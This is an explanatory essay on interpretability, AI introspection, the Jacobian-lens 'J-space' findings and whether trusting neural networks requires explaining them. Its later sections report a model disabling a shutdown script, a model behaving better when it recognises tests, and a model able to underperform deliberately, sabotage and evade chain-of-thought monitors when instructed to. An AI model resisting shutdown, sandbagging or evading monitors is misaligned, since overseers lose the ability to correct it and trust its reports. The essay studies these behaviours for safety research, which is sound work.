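A model can follow a simple hint within a single forward pass, so these tests concern the kind of influence that a chain of thought is most likely to omit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode. The models nearly always did the decoding in their chains of thought. This result agrees with the argument about layers and with Ericsson and Simon. A chain of thought is a much better record of the calculations that depend on it than of other influences.

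### Noticing an implanted concept

Researchers can test a model's reports about its activations more directly by changing the activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the vector was added at a suitable strength and position. It almost never reported an implanted thought when there was no vector. It sometimes reported the concept before writing anything that could have revealed it, so it wasn't just inferring the concept from its own text. But it failed in most trials, and naming a concept is much easier than explaining a skill.

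Training can improve such reports. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options, such as flats, by giving particular weights to features like size and noise. They didn't tell the model the weights, but its later estimates of them were roughly right. Practice at estimating them made it more accurate, even about choices it hadn't practised on. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their internal features stand for and which inputs or activations affect an answer. A model usually learned to describe itself better than another model learned to describe it. However, the answers used for training came from existing interpretability methods, so the descriptions can repeat those methods' mistakes.

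### Words a model is ready to write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that its reports depend on. They worked at Anthropic and mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, also concludes that the results don't settle the question.

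The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words an activation makes a model more likely to write. For each layer, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is a token's vector at that layer and h_final is the vector at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative is a table of how much each number in h_final changes when someone slightly changes each number in h. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects peculiar to one context. The model already has a matrix, W, that converts its final vectors into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens is therefore

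scores = W · J · h

The highest-scoring words are those that h would, on average, lead the model to write now or later. Each row of W · J is a direction in the activations that represents one token.

The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this word, the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions. An activation with 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant", for example, would then have 0.1 of "spider" and 0.9 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the answer matching the swapped-in word ranked first 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

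The J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together. Without this limit, the directions could combine to reproduce almost any activation, because a model has more tokens than dimensions. The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but it had a disproportionate effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues estimated the direction for the unstated intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it in two. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed.

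Verbal reports depended on the J-space even more. When the researchers repeated Lindsey's experiment with J-lens directions, the model named the implanted concept in most trials. They then switched off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at copying J-space content from token to token, and the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads didn't reduce it.

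### What still works when the words change

The most informative experiment on the two-process comparison used the same piece of information for several tasks. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French".

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
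| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar for eight passages. The model could evidently write Spanish and detect French without using the representation it used to report the language. In another test, it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model routinely uses a character count outside the J-space, and a question can bring that count into it.

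In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a test of whether the J-space helps to override a default answer, as Type 2 processing does in people. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France, and was asked either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the implied country. But it made the model about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one.

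Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and grammar judgements barely changed. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text held results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

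Anthropic summarises these results by saying that Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". But the removal also badly damaged its ability to translate and answer trivia questions. A fluent bilingual translates simple sentences with little effort but may find an exam exhausting, so the model's boundary between automatic and deliberate tasks differs from the human one. Gurnee and colleagues say one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. They also concede that they can't predict which tasks will need it, which is the difficulty Melnikoff and Bargh raised about people.

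### A workspace or a useful set of directions?

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, call the findings a landmark but point out differences from the brain. Human working memory holds three or four items. The J-space usually has about 25 active directions, though many of them relate to the same topic. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at once, and only one or two in any single layer. The brain also keeps a thought active by sending signals in loops, while information in a forward pass moves through the layers only once.

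In the same collection, which Anthropic commissioned, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that models have a privileged set of representations but aren't convinced that it forms a single workspace. The lens selects directions that affect what the model will write later, so it should tend to find influential ones even if they act through unrelated mechanisms. Evidence that a common mechanism controls what enters the J-space would answer this objection, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't found such a mechanism. The lens also misses concepts without a one-token name and doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, so it could show "dog" and "man" without showing which bit the other.

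Neel Nanda partly replicated the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He found weak but positive effects on verbal reports and reproduced the results on multilingual text, but not those on planning rhymes or on arithmetic. He suspects that these failures may be due to mistakes in his experiments or the model's weaker abilities. His results on two-step facts also raise the possibility that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne combines a general representation of Frenchness with one for capital cities, without identifying France as a separate step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation, but in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda still accepts that models have some kind of working memory within a forward pass and that the lens gives partial access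 to it.

### Reporting a result without its method

The two-process comparison predicts that a model can report the results its processes share, but not the practised steps that produce them. For example, when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. These numbers are a short symbolic account of the calculation, but they don't show how the model added 4 and 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku was describing a step of that kind when it falsely claimed to have carried the one. People who multiply 17 by 24 can similarly report the partial products, but not how they recalled that 7 × 4 is 28.

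A model should therefore answer more reliably when asked what it concluded at an intermediate stage than when asked how it reached that conclusion. Likewise, a chess network joined to a language model might be able to name a threat it had detected but not explain why it preferred one quiet position to another. Nobody has established how far this pattern extends, and a model trained on human explanations may give a fluent reason in either case.

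The comparison is misleading if people take "intuitive" to mean that a skill has no rules. Leela's look-ahead and the addition of angles in small networks both happen within a single forward pass. People can also explain a skill that its owner can't describe. The modular addition network can output only numbers, so it can't describe its method, but researchers worked out most of it, much as Polanyi did for cyclists.

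## Does trusting a network require explaining it?

People trusted cyclists long before Polanyi worked out how they balance, because they had seen cyclists stay upright. Trust in a network can rest on the same kind of evidence, but it may involve three claims. The first is that the network works on cases like those in its tests, and the second is that it will also work on unfamiliar ones. The third is that it has no harmful disposition, meaning a tendency to do damage in some circumstances, perhaps ones nobody has tried.

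For familiar kinds of cases, few ways of judging a network's reliability are better than testing it. If someone tests a network on 3,000 cases picked at random from those it will be used on, and it gets them all right, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%, without knowing how it works.

That calculation doesn't apply to cases from elsewhere. On the four on/off inputs, the three-line network always outputs 0 or 1, so a tester might conclude that its output is never negative. But at (2, 1) the output is −1. The network's formula gives 2 minus the sum of the inputs whenever that sum is above 1, so this result can be predicted without a test. The formula also proves that the output never exceeds 1, which no number of tests could establish.

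A harmful disposition is even harder to test for, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. An explanation could therefore be most useful for problems like this, which tests can miss, provided it accurately describes how the model works in the cases that matter.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Neural networks were the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

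A less accurate program learned readable rules, and one of them surprised the researchers: pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average.

The researchers didn't find this rule inside the neural networks, but inferred that the networks must have learned it too, since they were trained on similar records. The researchers also knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single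 weight that anyone could change.

An ordinary test would have counted the mistaken rule as accurate, because the test records come from the same hospitals as the training records. Suppose that 11% of all patients die, that 5% of asthmatics die when they get intensive care, and that 20% of them would die at home. A prediction of 5% for asthmatics is then correct on the test records too. The rule becomes dangerous only when doctors use the model to decide who goes home, because asthmatics who are sent home don't get the intensive care that kept their death rate at 5%.

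Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It has the form

risk score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where b is a constant and each xᵢ is one fact about the patient, such as age. Each fᵢ is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts. The model has 46 curves and ten pairs. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data. So the readable model gave up little or no accuracy. It learned the asthma rule again, along with similar rules for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and a doctor could delete or redraw any of them.

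### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that people should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that these models need not be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models improved the results much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

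Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms contain a mistake. Rudin reports that three readable rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does.

She also argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because then it would be a readable model that could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Even an explanation that always matched the model's output could mislead people about how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to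 predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record, so it could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never received it as an input.

Interventions can avoid ProPublica's mistake, since they show what a network uses as well as what its outputs correlate with. Rudin's point about the remaining 10% still holds for most of the accounts in earlier sections. But her alternative works best when the data come in a table with meaningful columns. She says that computer vision models can be made readable in some ways without losing accuracy, but nobody has a readable model that translates or writes software as well as a large network does. The sparse language models that Gao and colleagues trained needed at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary ones.

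### Medicines nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard of explanation that critics demand of opaque models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials refuted this.

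London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful tests of results should count for more than explanations. Choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler means some patients will go undiagnosed. He would restrict each model to tasks for which it has been validated, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and would compare it with current practice in trials before doctors rely on it.

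On London's reading, the pneumonia models correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which their data could show, and the mistake would have been to use them to answer a different question. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. London adds that a readable model can encourage the same mistake, because people may treat a sensible-looking association as a cause.

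A trial of the pneumonia networks would probably have revealed the problem, but only after some asthmatics had been sent home. Trials of medicines carry the same risk. Researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene early because participants who took it with vitamin A developed more lung cancer. Reading a model can reveal an error before anyone is hurt, but only if the reader knows enough to recognise it. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have accepted an equally false rule about an unfamiliar blood test.

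Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend reliability more generally. They write about computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results if the process is reliable, and they name four sources of evidence for reliability. Verification and validation check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world. Robustness analysis checks whether a result holds when the assumptions change. The other two are the record of past successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts.

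They expect much of this to apply to other uses of computers, but neural networks have a disadvantage. A weather simulation contains equations that physicists already had reason to believe, so engineers can check the program against them. No such equations exist for recognising a face, so trust in a network has to rest mainly on its results. Those results can also be less robust than they look. Llama 3 8B, for example, did far worse on multiplications when they were presented as word problems instead of Python code.

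### A stricter standard for machines?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues object that people are opaque too. Judges and doctors often can't give the real causes of their decisions, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers confidently denied an influence that had affected them. Yet in three experiments, psychologists found that people ask for less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

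Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, states the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument because the second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, since the opacity of judges could be a reason to want more transparency from judges too. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a double standard in two kinds of situation.

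Networks and human experts differ in practical ways that justify treating them differently. A flaw in a doctor's judgement affects only that doctor's patients, while a flaw in a network can affect every hospital that uses it on the same day. People also know from long experience how other people tend to fail, but ordinary experience of Go players would not lead anyone to expect KataGo's blindness to rings. But researchers can run a network on a million cases, change one detail and run it again, which they can't do with a judge. The comparison therefore supports asking for more evidence about networks, though some of that evidence can come from tests.

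*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act on their own, but doesn't extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor can look again at a scan the system has flagged, but this check is weaker when the system recommends doing nothing.

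### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists faced a similar question about human experts. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Neither condition requires the expert to explain the intuition. Firefighters and chess players can meet both, but people who pick shares or make long-term political forecasts usually can't. An expert's confidence is poor evidence of whether the intuition can be trusted.

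Networks that play board games meet these conditions better than any person. The rules never change, every game has a definite result, and a network can play millions of games. KataGo's defeats show that a network also needs practice with the relevant kind of position. Kahneman and Klein noticed something similar in people, who are often expert in some parts of a job but not others, and lack a clear sense of where their expertise stops.

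The pneumonia networks had plenty of cases and an unambiguous outcome, but the feedback was misleading because treatment affected the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who felt his patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. He was often right because he was spreading the infection by not washing his hands between patients. In both cases, the feedback supported a false conclusion.

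A language model in its main stage of training receives exact feedback on every token it predicts, but much less on whether its advice turned out well a year later. Training would never correct a disposition to misbehave only when nobody was checking. So the two conditions can justify trust in a network's skill on familiar cases, but they give no assurance about hidden dispositions. They also don't automatically favour human judgement. Kahneman and Klein point out that statistical formulas often beat experts where cues predict outcomes only weakly, because the formulas apply those cues consistently.

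### Code that comes with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a way to combine a network's skill with a guarantee. A network first learns the task. Automated interpretability then extracts what it has learned as ordinary code, and a theorem prover shows that the code satisfies a written requirement. The prover may be an AI system that nobody understands, because a short, simple program can check every step of a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path that guarantees controlled artificial general intelligence.

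Tegmark and others took a small step in this direction in 2024, when they automatically extracted Python programs from recurrent networks for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. For richer skills, the proposal faces the same difficulties as every extraction method. If people run the extracted code instead of the network, the code doesn't have to match the network, but they lose any skill that the extraction missed. If they keep running the network, a proof about the code holds for the network only where the two agree, and an exact translation can run to millions of lines even for a small transformer.

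Someone also has to write the requirement. To prove that a program never sends home a patient with dangerous pneumonia, a programmer would have to define dangerous pneumonia in terms of measurements such as age and heart rate. That definition is much of what the network was supposed to learn.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects more sweeping objections. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that a proof about the real world depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists may later revise. A more immediate worry is that it also depends on ordinary assumptions, such as that a sensor works or that a nurse types the right number. The paper also reports a suspicion that nobody can prove anything interesting about extremely complex systems. Engineers could get around this by refusing to run any system that lacks a proof, but they might then have to do without the most capable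 ones.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest requiring a system, even an inscrutable one, to prove that each action it recommends stays within agreed limits, which doesn't need extraction. If a network outputs 91 = 7 × 13, anyone can check the multiplication without knowing how the network found the factors. Such a check justifies trusting the answer without explaining the skill that produced it. This works for mathematics and some software, but nobody can state what makes medical advice good or a summary honest precisely enough to prove that an answer meets the requirement.

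### A brain scan for models

Explanation seems most necessary to support the claim that a network has no harmful disposition. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, because a deceptive model would try to look honest. He hopes for something like a brain scan that has a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that users could exploit. He bets strongly that researchers will have one within five to ten years, and he reports that Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

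His best evidence is an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also admits that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott note that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, they argue, the model could have been far smaller. A shorter explanation also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also think interpretability research has a poor record. Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one behaviour in Chinchilla,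 a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Their argument about size is convincing if the goal is a complete account of a large model, but Amodei's scan would only have to answer particular questions, such as whether the model believes what it is writing. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because a harmful disposition may itself be a rare case. But it also applies to the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which is to find patterns across many neurons that represent a general trait, such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. A pattern that researchers identified from ordinary examples could fail on unusual ones, just as a description of a single neuron could.

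Later that year, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Nanda had already said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the team's new approach. Researchers choose a task that measures progress towards a real safety goal, try the simplest methods first, and use a model's internals only where they help.

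One of its examples didn't require looking inside the network. In an experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that this possible sign of a harmful disposition came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish its mathematics problems and let itself be shut down. They confirmed this by telling it that the shutdown took absolute priority, after which it always complied.

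In another case, the evaluators did need to look inside the network. Anthropic's usual tests found misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour contrary to what its developers intend) in 0% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Subtracting a direction can put a model into a state it would never otherwise reach, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate outside tests. The result still showed that the original 0% couldn't be relied on by itself, and the team only had to find one direction to show this, without explaining the whole model.

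*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach tends to displace work aimed at understanding, because researchers who study a network's internals must compete on each task with methods that ignore the internals and take less work. The projects that survive are then those that improve a score. The paper adds that tools for translating activations into sentences can describe thoughts the model never had. The danger is real, but the earlier sections contain many attractive explanations that failed a test, and a team that never measures its work against an outside task has no protection against such explanations.

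### Finding something and finding nothing

Detecting Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests is an example of what a partial account can do well. Researchers can show that a mechanism is present by finding it once and intervening to confirm that it affects behaviour, even if they understand little else about the model. Showing that a harmful mechanism is absent is harder, because they would have to rule out every part and combination of parts that could produce it, on every input that could trigger it. If a search finds nothing, the mechanism could still be in the part of the model that remains unexplained, even if that is only a tenth.

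Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain harmful disposition, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds the disposition, the chance rises to 100%, but if it finds nothing, the remaining chance depends on what share of such dispositions the audit would catch.

| Share of such dispositions the audit would catch | Chance that one remains after a clean audit |
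|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A weak audit that finds nothing is therefore hardly reassuring. In practice, audits also raise false alarms, but researchers can check an alarm with further experiments, while a clean result gives them nothing to investigate.

Nobody knows which row describes today's tools. Exercises like the one Amodei describes can give an estimate, since the organisers know what flaw they planted. But a flaw planted through deliberate training may be easier to find than one that arose by accident or one that a capable model has reason to hide.

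The three-line network is an exception, because its formula covers every input. Compact proofs extend this kind of guarantee to small transformers, but they have to allow for the worst case wherever the model is unexplained. So much of a large model is unexplained that these allowances would make the guarantee worthless.

### What OpenAI relied on in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes, mainly from behavioural evidence, that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult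 or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time.

This is useful evidence about situations like those in the tests. The number of attempts determines how much a rate of 0% rules out. If a behavior never appears in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be about 3%. Sonnet 4.5 also had a rate of 0% before Anthropic examined its internals. OpenAI's overview cites no evidence from Astra's activations in its seven main points. The closest thing to internal evidence is the chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors read along with the model's actions.

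The overview also states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, which roughly means that people or programs are less able to detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that require little reasoning. This fits the evidence that models tend to write out the calculations they can't finish in a single forward pass.

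Most of these findings come from experiments in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show an ability to evade monitoring rather than an inclination to. But they also weaken the evidence about inclination, because a chain of thought with less incriminating content could come from a model that has fewer bad intentions or from one that writes fewer of them down, and a monitor that reads only the text can't tell which. OpenAI concludes that the results reinforce the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

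The architecture of future models may increase that need. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's use of looped transformers, which send a token's vectors through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. Each extra loop lets a model do more of a long calculation without writing it down. Several of the experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.
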